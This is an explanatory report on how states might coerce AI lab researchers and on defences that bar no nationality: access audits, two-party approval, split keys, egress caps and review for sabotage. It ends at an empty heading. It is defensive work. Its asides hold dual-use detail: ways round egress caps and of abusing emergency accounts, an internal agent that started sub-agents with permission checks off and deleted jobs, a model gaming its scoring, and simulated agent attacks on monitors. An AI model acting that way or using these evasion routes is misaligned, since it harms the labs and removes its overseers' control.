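# Protecting AI researchers from state coercion without barring nationalities

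## How states put pressure on AI researchers, and what these defences try to do

Foreign governments want things held by the companies that train the most capable AI models, most obviously the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). A government can try to get the weights by hacking, by paying someone, or by having its own people apply for jobs at the company. It can also threaten someone who already works there.

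A coerced insider is an employee with legitimate access who acts for an outside party because of threats to harm them or people they care about. When a state coerces an employee who lives abroad, this is a form of transnational repression, in which a state intimidates or punishes people outside its borders, often through relatives at home. The best-known victims are exiled dissidents and journalists, but a state may also have reason to threaten an AI researcher with no political involvement because of what they can access at work.

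American reporting on spying in the AI industry mostly concerns China. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors also pose a threat, according to the news agency IANS's summary of the investigation, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Dorfman and Cadell (2026) write in *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* that American allies such as France and Israel spy there too. Spying does not necessarily involve coercion, and a state can threaten only people over whom it has some hold.

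### Coercion, bribery, ideology and deception

Most recruitment by intelligence services seems to involve no threat. Horace Frank, who oversaw intelligence at the Los Angeles Police Department, told Winton and Jarvie (2026) for *China's spy network in the Golden State* that the weaknesses China exploits are "sex, money, ego and ambition", a list that does not include fear.

Bribery, broadly defined to include job offers and investment, leaves the employee better off. IANS reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department says he took over 2,000 pages on Google's AI infrastructure to help China, and according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), he did so after receiving recruitment offers from a Chinese firm. An ideological recruit, by contrast, acts out of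 conviction and may refuse payment.

States can deceive researchers into helping them unknowingly. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, found that Chinese hackers posed as AI policy experts, proposed joint projects to other experts, and then steered them to websites that stole passwords. One of the people they impersonated was Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has suggested that more than 100 researchers may have unwittingly served Chinese intelligence after a China-linked institution funded their work.

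A coerced insider usually wants the coercion to stop, whereas someone who sells secrets profits from the arrangement and will hide it for as long as it pays. An employee whose mother has had a visit from the police may well prefer to tell the employer, if telling would not make matters worse. Heavy punishment is a sensible way to deter thieves, but it can backfire with a coerced employee, because fear of prosecution is another reason to keep quiet.

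In practice the categories overlap. A paid consultancy or an affair can turn into blackmail once the employee has something to hide, and a person caught selling secrets has an incentive to claim they were forced.

### How coercion proceeds

To decide where to put defences, an analyst can divide coercion into seven stages: choosing a target, finding leverage, the approach, the threat, the demand, delivery, and repeated demands. Real operations can skip stages or take them in another order.

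A state first has to find someone it can reach who can get what it wants, and lists of names help. According to The Korea Daily, in 2023 the wife of a man working for China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, photographed a roster of Chinese-American recruits at a US Navy recruiting office in California to collect profiles of possible sources. AI researchers are easy to find because their names are on their papers and anyone can look up where they now work.

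Next, the state looks for leverage, something the person fears losing. If the target has family in that country, the state's own records may be enough. If there is no leverage to find, an intelligence service can create some, for instance through a romance.

An approach is a first contact by someone acting, or probably acting, for a foreign state, and it rarely looks like one. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, described approaches to executives that begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, with no early request for secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) lists warning signs that include a relationship that moves unusually quickly, persistent questions about sensitive matters, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. In 2026, according to IANS, a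 woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She told him she came from a small California town near his, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team, and he later learned that she was most likely a spy. Such friendly contact helps a state that plans to make threats later, because it shows what the person has access to and may produce leverage over them.

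A threat works only if the employee believes that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it. The threat can be unspoken, and an official probably only has to mention a brother's business licence. In one documented case, a Chinese man moved to the United States in 2015 and settled in Oregon as a permanent resident. An operative under the Ministry of State Security recruited him in 2021, and he went on to find a source inside the US Navy and photograph a naval base in Washington state. After their arrest, both men said they had not been free to refuse the ministry, The Korea Daily reports. People under arrest have an interest in saying this, and their statement includes no specific threat, but it is a fair description of how such pressure can feel.

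The first demand may be small, such as a request for an organisation chart, which lets the coercer check that the threat works and gets the employee used to obeying. Delivery covers both the act and the hand-over. At this point a coerced insider looks much like a willing one, because either has to move files, enter a room or change code. Ding, for example, uploaded his documents to the cloud. The transfer of knowledge is harder to detect, because an employee can pass it on in conversation.

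After an employee hands something over, the state can demand more. By then the employee has broken company rules and probably the law, so the state can add a threat of exposure to its original threat. This makes the second demand harder to refuse than the first. The employee also has more to lose by going to the employer after each delivery, whereas someone who reports at the threat stage has nothing to confess. This escalation is the main argument for an amnesty, a promise not to punish some past wrongdoing if the person discloses it.

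### What a state can hold over a researcher

A state differs from an ordinary blackmailer mainly in its power over a researcher's relatives in its own country. It can question them, have them fired or detain them, and neither the researcher's employer nor the host government has any authority there. In countries such as China, where some citizens need official approval to travel abroad, it can also stop them from leaving.

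Researchers who visit their home country are under its government's jurisdiction, and officials can arrest them or stop them from leaving. This risk also puts pressure on researchers who stay away, because refusing a demand may mean never seeing a parent again.

Immigration status is a more awkward case because the host government controls it. A foreign worker whose visa depends on a job has reason to fear anything that might end that job, including an honest report to the security team. US authorities approved 219 Anthropic beneficiaries for the H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised work, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. The Trump administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers may stay after losing a job. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI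 policy might provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The company was worried about the US government, but the same insecurity also helps a foreign state trying to coerce a worker, even if that state did nothing to create it.

Compromising material is anything the researcher wants to hide, such as an affair, a debt or an undeclared payment. IANS reports that a member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled over the past year. This is one person's estimate, given without a count, so the increase could be a few cases or a great many.

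Physical threats range from stalking to assault. To carry them out, a state needs agents or hired help in the country where the researcher lives, which makes them riskier for the state than pressure on the researcher's family in the home country. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of the American software company Palantir.

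### What the coercer can demand

Model weights are the target that gets the most attention, because a single successful theft hands over a working model. A state may instead demand sabotage, in which the employee damages a training run, plants a hidden flaw in a model or weakens its safeguards. Sabotage may be harder to spot than theft, because researchers routinely change code and models as part of their work.

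A state may instead want knowledge. This includes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods and results that make AI training or use more efficient, and tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people have not written down. Ding's 2,000 pages were about infrastructure, and a competitor could learn from them without obtaining a model.

An employee can also help someone else gain access by lending credentials, connecting a device, recommending an applicant or arranging an introduction. US prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and they have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, but the allegation illustrates what someone with an ordinary office pass could do. The most modest demand is for information about colleagues, such as who has access to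 what, who is in debt and where their parents live. Providing it requires little of the employee and doesn't involve moving a protected file, but it helps the state choose its next targets.

### How little is on the record

Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, in Constantin's paraphrase. It also wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it. Companies use such filings to list whatever might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on employees is weak evidence that it has happened.

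None of the press reports cited here contains a documented case of a foreign state using threats to make an employee of an AI laboratory act for it. Press coverage multiplied in November 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies the allegation, and Huang has told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy. The New York Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, but nobody threatens an employee or an employee's family in the cases that IANS summarises. The Oregon man did claim coercion, but his targets were naval.

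Coercion of laboratory staff may be rare, since money and flattery are easier to use and produce a more willing source. It may also be hidden. Former FBI officials told Dorfman and Cadell that companies and US officials have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage cases for fear of hurting business. Victims have their own reasons to stay silent, and when coercion succeeds, neither side wants to talk about it. Official counts do not settle the question. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which works with American defence contractors, identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, but its figures cover contractors and universities with security clearances and leave out AI firms outside that group.

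Companies are meanwhile spending money to counter espionage in general. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, against 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22, according to figures from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs that Ma cites. With this little evidence about coercion, it makes sense to begin with measures that would be worth having even if coercion proved rare. Limits on what one employee can do also stop thieves, and a reporting channel also catches honey traps. Help for relatives abroad is useful only where the threats are real, so the case for it depends much more on evidence that is not public.

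### Defences that bar nobody

An obvious response is to keep nationals of the countries concerned away from sensitive work. US law already does this to some extent. Anthropic noted in its filing that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to see technology or source code even inside the United States, according to Zhou. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings.

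A non-exclusionary measure is a defence that applies to staff by role, access or conduct and bars nobody because of nationality. A rule that two people must approve any copy of a model's weights qualifies, since it applies to everyone who could ask for a copy. Closer monitoring of Chinese-born staff does not qualify because it picks people out by origin, even though it bars nobody. An offer of legal help to any employee with relatives under threat qualifies, even though staff from some countries will need it more often.

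Nationality is only a rough guide to who is exposed to state pressure. The argument for a nationality bar is that family and travel tie people to particular states, that nationality is easy to check, and that a bar works without any cooperation from the person. But the Google engineer at the gym apparently grew up in California, and a citizenship test would pass a naturalised American with parents in Tehran while failing a foreign researcher whose whole family has emigrated. Colleagues of the same background may also conclude that their employer sees them as a danger, which could make them less willing to report a threat.

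Defences that don't bar nationalities interrupt coercion at different stages. Some limit what an employee can do. For example, two-party authorisation requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action, and an egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. Others make it easier or safer for the employee to report the pressure.

| Measure | Stage it acts on | What it changes |
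|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorisation, egress limits | Demand, delivery | One employee cannot complete the act alone |
| Telling outsiders about those limits | Choosing a target, threat | The state expects less from threatening any one person |
| Defensive briefing (a talk on how a person may be targeted and what to do) | Approach | The employee recognises the contact early |
| Confidential reporting channel | Approach, threat, demand | The company learns of the pressure before delivery |
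| No-fault disclosure (a promise that reporting will not in itself lead to punishment) | Approach, threat | The employee has less to fear from reporting |
| Amnesty | Repeated demands | Past deliveries lose some of their force as blackmail |
| Legal and relocation help | Finding leverage, threat | The state has less to threaten with |
| Duress signal (a hidden sign, such as an alternative PIN) | Delivery | The employee can seem to obey while alerting defenders |
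| Government outreach | Approach, threat | Companies get warnings, and victims get help that no employer can give |

Companies can do little to stop a state from finding leverage over a researcher. A government can look up the researcher's parents in its own registers, and relocation helps only those relatives who are willing and able to leave. Most other measures depend on the employee recognising the pressure and telling somebody. Access limits are important because they work even when an employee is too frightened to speak or is lying. But they can't protect what employees know, since nobody needs a second person's approval to describe a training method from memory.

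## Arranging access so that no single employee can steal or sabotage a model

A company cannot set access limits well until it knows what its staff can already do, which it can find out by auditing roles. For each role, an auditor asks what one person acting alone could copy, change or switch off, how fast they could do it, and who would notice. Because these questions are about what the job allows, the auditor doesn't need to judge anyone's loyalty or know where they were born.

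### The role audit

At an imaginary AI company that has given the problem little thought, the answers for four roles might look like this.

| Role | Could copy alone | Could change or switch off alone | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Training code, and the weights of models they study | Training data, scoring rules, test results | Minutes for code, hours for weights | A network monitor might catch the copying; perhaps nobody would catch a subtle change |
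| Infrastructure engineer | Stored weights and backups | Network rules, running jobs, deployed software | Minutes to hours | Colleagues, if something breaks |
| Security administrator | Anything, after granting themselves permission | Approval rules, alerts, logs | Minutes | Perhaps nobody, since this person runs the alerts |
| Executive | Plans, and whatever staff send on request | Priorities, exceptions to the rules | One phone call | The subordinate who takes the call |

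Researchers often have more access than their work requires. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that most uses of a model do not call for flexible access to the full weights. Someone who studies a model's answers can send it questions and read the replies, so losing access to the weights would hinder their work little. Researchers' ability to sabotage a model is harder to remove, because their job involves changing code and data.

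Infrastructure engineers run the machines that store the weights, so their role probably poses the greatest risk of theft. The auditor should count technicians at cloud providers in this group, since a developer that rents computers depends on people it doesn't employ.

A security administrator who has no permission to read weights may still be able to grant it. They may also be able to disable the monitoring that would reveal a theft, and an episode at Anthropic suggests how long that could go unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting disabled the filters that block dangerous biology questions on platforms where outside contractors rated Anthropic's models. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),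 on the security blog rud.is. A coerced administrator would look for that kind of setting, though this episode did not involve weights.

Executives may have no account on the relevant systems, but they could still give an order that a junior engineer doesn't feel able to refuse. Their requests should therefore go through the same approval as everyone else's.

The audit also has to cover the AI agents that staff run, because an agent can use any permissions it gets from its user. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover that employee, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing, rud.is reports. If the agent had copied files instead, nothing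 would have gone missing to alert anyone.

The audit should also cover contractors. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The company closed the route the same day, but it had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use the models but did not reach the weights.

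An audit can also supply figures for regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to tell regulators how many people have each level of access. It recommends putting this in a confidential annex, because a public account of a company's insider defences could guide a malicious insider.

### Fewer holders, and shorter access

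The simplest control is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose that 40 employees have access, and that in a given year a state has a 1% chance of coercing each of them, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a real figure. The chance that the state coerces at least one of them is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, and the chance that it coerces two or more is 6%. If only five employees have access, those chances fall to 4.9% and 0.1%.

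A state would probably put more effort into coercing each of five holders than each of 40, but the risk per person would have to rise from 1% to about 7.7% before the five were as likely as the 40 to include a coerced person.

More seriously, the calculation treats each person's risk as independent of everyone else's. A state that wants a model will probably press several people in the same period. Some of them may have family in the same country, and the first to give in can tell the state who else has access. Suppose that no state tries in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a state tries hard enough to have a 10% chance of succeeding with each holder. Each person's overall risk is still 1% a year.

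| Number of holders | At least one coerced, independent risks | At least two, independent risks | At least one, campaign in one year out of ten | At least two, campaign in one year out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

If a state coerces employees in campaigns rather than independently, it coerces at least one employee less often, but when it does, it is much more likely to coerce a second one too. With five people holding access, the chance that two are coerced rises about eightfold. Requiring two people still helps a lot, but a company that multiplies small independent probabilities together will underestimate its risk.

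Access can also be granted per task, so that nobody has standing permission. An engineer requests access to one model for one job, and the permission lapses after a few hours. A coerced employee therefore has to make a recorded request, with a reason, before handing anything over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it gives no figures.

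However, a state still has reason to coerce employees who can request access. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reflects this in its definition of "sophisticated insiders", which includes staff who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights. An auditor who counts only the people with access today will underestimate how many employees are worth coercing.

### Two-party authorisation

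Under two-party authorisation, an engineer submits a request, specifying the file, the purpose and the time needed. The system shows an approver what the command will do and runs it only if they agree. Software has to enforce this, because a written policy will not stop someone acting under threat.

The requester should not get to choose the approver. Suppose a state has coerced two of the five employees with access. If they can approve each other's requests, requiring approval does not stop them. If the system instead picks one of the other four at random, a request from one has only a one-in-four chance of reaching the other, and otherwise it goes to a colleague who may ask questions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises organisations to consider rotating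 approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. The approver also should not report to the requester, because subordinates will put up little resistance to an executive's request.

Choosing each pair of approvers at random from different teams and offices makes it harder for a single state to coerce both. This gives some of the protection that pairing people of different nationalities would, without sorting staff by origin.

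Inattention is probably a bigger problem than double coercion. Suppose approvers accept half of all requests without reading them. With five holders and independent risks, the chance that one is coerced and gets a theft approved is about 2.5% (half of 4.9%), or 25 times the chance that a state has coerced two people. The figure of half is invented, but there is evidence that people approve requests carelessly. Anthropic found that its staff's reviews of commands proposed by an AI coding agent seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Its explanation was that people stop being careful because almost all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

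Requests for model weights are rarer than coding commands, so approvers may take them more seriously. A company can encourage this by keeping such requests rare, having the approver write down what each one is for, and occasionally sending a false request to see who catches it. An approver who is also under threat could use a duress signal, if the system has one.

Emergency accounts are another weakness. Most systems have one for when a service fails and no approver answers. NIST asks organisations to weigh the risks of a two-person rule where safety depends on an immediate response. A coerced insider can wait for an emergency, or cause one, in order to use the account. The company can give emergency accounts permission to restart and restore systems but not to export weights, and it can alert several people whenever anyone uses one.

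If one administrator of the approval system can add an approver, or change the number of approvals from two to one, the company still has a single point of failure. Changes to the rules therefore need approval from two people as well, and the logs should go to a system that a different team controls.

### Split keys

Encryption offers a way around the administrator problem. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key among n holders, so that any m of them can decrypt the weights together but fewer than m can't.

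In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method for splitting a key among several people. If any two of them should be able to recover the key, it is represented as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets a different point on the line. Two points are enough to determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point is useless on its own because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. If the company wants to require three people, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

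An administrator can get around an ordinary approval rule by rewriting the software that enforces it. Rewriting the software is not enough to get around a split key, because no single person or machine has the whole key. Thiergart and colleagues accept either method for enforcing two-person control.

Raising m makes theft harder but obstruction easier. With three of five, a state has to coerce three people, and work can continue when two holders are ill or on holiday. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being coerced, the chance that a state coerces three or more is about 1 in 100,000. If states mount campaigns in one year out of ten, and each holder's average risk is still 1%, the chance is roughly 1 in 1,200. However, three holders who refuse can lock the company out of its own model.

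When the holders of a split key combine their shares, whoever controls the machine they use can copy the whole key. The shares should be combined only inside a device that uses the key without ever revealing it.

### Egress limits

Egress limits help prevent theft because model weights are so large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 93 days to copy out at 1 megabit per second and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

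Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on Weight Enclaves, their term for the sealed networks that hold weights. A hardware cap holds even if nobody notices the theft and the thief has an administrator's password. The people to protect are then those who can replace or reconfigure the hardware.

A thief can shorten the 93 days to about 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. A thief can also send data out through several exits at once, each with its own cap. A monthly limit on the total leaving through all exits, with an alarm set well below it, addresses both methods.

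A cap on data leaving the enclave is harder to reconcile with ordinary business. One megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research group but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing more inside the enclave, such as stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. They concede that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave the enclave, and that otherwise a company needs different controls. They also require larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people should accompany each drive.

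A bandwidth cap does little to stop the theft of small files. If the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google came to 50 megabytes, he could have sent them in under seven minutes with a cap of 1 megabit per second. A cap also doesn't stop researchers from leaving with what they remember.

### Keeping weights inside the hardware

The strongest version of these controls would prevent anyone from ever handling readable weights. The weights would be encrypted in storage, and a chip would decrypt them only inside itself while running the model. With this approach, called confidential computing, the engineer who runs the host computer could copy only encrypted data.

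Current chips only partly protect model weights from an employee with access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area of the computer's main processor, and that commercial products aren't designed to resist physical tampering. Chip designers need years to add such features, so AI developers have to ask for them early. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The module is a proposal for something to be designed and built, so companies can't buy one today.

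Even a flawless chip would leak the weights if it ran code that prints them out, so it must accept only code that the company has signed. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might extract data by chaining together operations that are harmless individually. Whoever holds the signing key can authorise any code, so it is a good key to split among several employees.

### Reviewing changes for sabotage

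Egress limits don't stop an employee from damaging a model in place. Delaney and colleagues describe how a malicious insider could corrupt training code, or poison the data and tests used for later models, with effects that build up over time and may be hard to detect.

The main defence is a two-person rule, under which a second person reviews each change before it takes effect. Reviewers should ask what the change does and leave aside why the author made it. A flaw planted under threat can look identical to a mistake, and focusing on effects lets reviewers catch both without accusing anyone.

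Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so that nobody can type a command there and run it immediately. All code would have to be tested and signed first. Elsewhere on the protected network, they would allow experiments in confined environments without full human review, because research would otherwise become extremely slow.

Anthropic uses an AI model to compare the stated purpose of a code change with its effects. The check mostly covers infrastructure code, because researchers merge their work into the main codebase less consistently. A coerced researcher would therefore be working where the check covers less of the code.

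Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for about a month in April 2026. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm. These appear to have been honest errors, but deliberate sabotage could have got past review the same way.

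Automated review helps against coercion in particular because a state can't pressure the reviewer by threatening relatives. In tests that Anthropic described in February, an AI supervisor flagged 91% of 187 simulated attacks by a coding agent, and nearly all the attacks in two other sets. An employee who knew how the supervisor worked would probably evade it more often than a simulated agent. Coverage is also uneven. According to rud.is, by August Anthropic was checking 25% of the more consequential actions from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools.

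Since some sabotage will get through, the company also needs to be able to undo it. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to game its scoring, so it went back to a copy saved before the problem, discarding three days of work. Restoring a saved copy works against sabotage too, provided the people who can alter the current model cannot delete the old copies.

### What RAND's levels and the SL5 standard ask

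RAND's scale for protecting weights runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. It calls for staff to use weights through interfaces that resist copying, so that most people never have the file. SL4 and SL5 extend protection to state attackers. RAND includes extortion among its 38 ways of stealing weights, but the levels draw on interviews with 32 experts, only two of them specialists in insider threats, so they are better read as informed judgement about coercion than as measurement.

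The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the draft SL5 standard in March 2026 with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. The standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels based on its access, from ordinary corporate access at the first level to custody of weights at the fifth. Any two-person approval involving weights must include at least one custodian of the weights. Rooms containing protected information must have two authorised people in them at all times, and everyone below the fifth level needs an escort there.

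Staff have more obligations to the company at higher levels. From the third level, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and from the fifth, they must accept restrictions after leaving. Everybody fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

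The levels are assigned by job and bar nobody by nationality, but the vetting might do so indirectly. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens as an open question, and they doubt that private vetting is enough against a state. A later edition describes two routes that the SL5 Task Force is developing. One is based on the company's own sensitivity levels, and the other on a formal partnership with government investigators. The government route would give stronger assurance, but US security clearances normally require citizenship, and a partnership with the same requirement would exclude people by nationality.

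### What developers say they do

Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 list ten controls on model weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, limits on outbound data slow copying, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Only approved devices can connect, and only approved software can run on them. By August the company had also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

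Anthropic's current protections aim to stop most criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Its February report explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, including through "insider compromise", and any insider with persistent access to systems that process weights. A coerced engineer with that access belongs to both groups. According to rud.is, Anthropic repeated in August that these attackers were out of scope and said that no leading developer yet meets the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell which ones have known gaps.

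*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly security level 3 (SL3). SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so that rating looks generous for a company that excludes the insiders with the most access from that coverage. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5.

The public evidence on other developers is older. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who also led the RAND study, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no specific security commitments for comparable models. Both companies may have gone further since. Nevo wants limits on how fast anyone can read weights and a ban on anyone changing them alone. He suggests that people who could still undermine security alone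 may one day need special protection.

Nobody has publicly tested these controls against a coerced insider. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers had already shared copies with selected outsiders. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by governments, found no publicly documented theft of a leading developer's weights up to December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

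## Telling outsiders that no individual can hand over the weights

An access limit protects the weights even if no one outside the company knows about it, but it protects the employee only if the state knows. Otherwise the state will make its threat, learn that the employee can't hand over the weights, and perhaps carry out the threat anyway.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*), explained why being unable to comply with a threat can be an advantage. Some trucks carried signs with the words "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", so a robber had no reason to threaten the driver. Schelling thought that time locks on bank vaults served much the same purpose, and that assigning watchmen in random pairs protected them from threats as well as limiting bribery. The secret ballot also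 protects voters who fear coercion, though it is a nuisance to those who want to sell their votes.

Schelling's argument requires the coercer to learn of the target's inability to comply before making the threat. Afterwards "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town", because the coercer may already have staked its reputation on punishing anyone who doesn't comply.

### The coercer's calculation

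A state deciding whether to threaten an employee can weigh four things: the chance that the employee complies (p), the chance that complying gets the state anything (q), the value of the asset (V), and the expected harm to the state from exposure (E). The threat is worth making if p × q × V is greater than E. A real state would also count the cost of the operation and compare the threat with bribery or hacking.

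As an invented example, suppose an employee has a 30% chance of complying and the weights are worth 1,000 units to the state. Exposure has a 40% chance of happening and would do 50 units of damage to the state through sanctions, expelled diplomats and lost agents, so E is 20.

| Situation | Chance that complying delivers | Expected gain | Expected cost of exposure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee can copy the weights | 50% | 150 | 20 | +130 |
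| One employee cannot, and the state knows it | 1% | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| As above, but the weights are worth ten times as much | 1% | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| As the second row, but exposure costs a tenth as much | 1% | 3 | 2 | +1 |

Threatening a researcher is no longer worthwhile for a state once the chance of getting the weights falls below about 6.7%. But the state acts on its own estimate of that chance, so if it still believes the chance is 50%, it will make the threat, however good the controls are.

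The last two rows are discouraging. A state may value a leading model very highly, and its police risk little by questioning a researcher's mother in her flat, since the government can deny everything. Such a state will be deterred only if the chance of getting the weights is close to zero, so merely making theft difficult may not be enough.

### Evidence from robbery

Robbers face a similar choice when staff can't open the safe. In the Australian state of Victoria, the public betting agency gave its shops time-locked cash boxes in late 1980, a year later capped the cash in each selling drawer at A$500, and put time locks on the main safes in late 1987. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) reports 40 armed robberies of the shops in 1979, 14 in 1988 and one, which netted A$5, in the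 first half of 1989. Robberies of commercial premises in general rose from 303 in 1979 to 437 in 1987, then fell to 262 in 1988.

The decline was uneven. Betting shop robberies jumped from 10 in 1986 to 28 in 1987, before the agency fitted locks to the main safes. Clarke and McGrath suggest that news of the new locks took time to reach criminals, which would make publicity important. But the study can't separate the effect of the notices from that of the safes.

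Pharmacies have adopted time-delay safes more recently. Staff enter a code and then must wait, usually at least five minutes in the Canadian provinces that require the safes. The average pharmacy robbery takes less than two minutes. The figures below appear in *Time-delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (Ontario Pharmacists Association, 2023), *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (Alberta College of Pharmacy, 2023), *Time-Delayed Safes* (Ontario College of Pharmacists) and the policing magazine Blue Line.

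| Where and when the safes arrived | Change in pharmacy robberies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Walgreens, 1,400 US stores, 2009 | Down 76% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| CVS, Indianapolis, 2015 | Down 70% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| CVS, 20 more US states | Down 50% | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| British Columbia, 2015 | From 36 in 2013/14 to 2 in 2016/17 | Blue Line |
| Calgary, July 2022 | From 89 in 2021 to 3 in 2023, up to 26 September | Alberta College of Pharmacy |
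| Toronto, 2023–24 | Down 82% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024 | Ontario College of Pharmacists |

These are mostly before-and-after counts from organisations that chose or promoted the safes. Companies and regulators tend to act when robberies peak, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Other measures arrived at the same time, including cameras and alarms in British Columbia. Regulators often quote a 94% fall there, but that figure comes from one statistical model of robberies in the city of Vancouver. A fuller model put the fall at 83%, and neither approach detected an effect on Vancouver Island, where robberies were rare. Still, the safes probably helped, since robberies fell sharply in so many places.

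Signs on their own have less support. Clarke and McGrath cite a 1988 study of Florida convenience stores in which robbers were no less likely to target stores with signs about special safes and limited cash. Perhaps the robbers didn't believe the signs, or thought the money in the till was worth taking anyway.

### Where the robbers went

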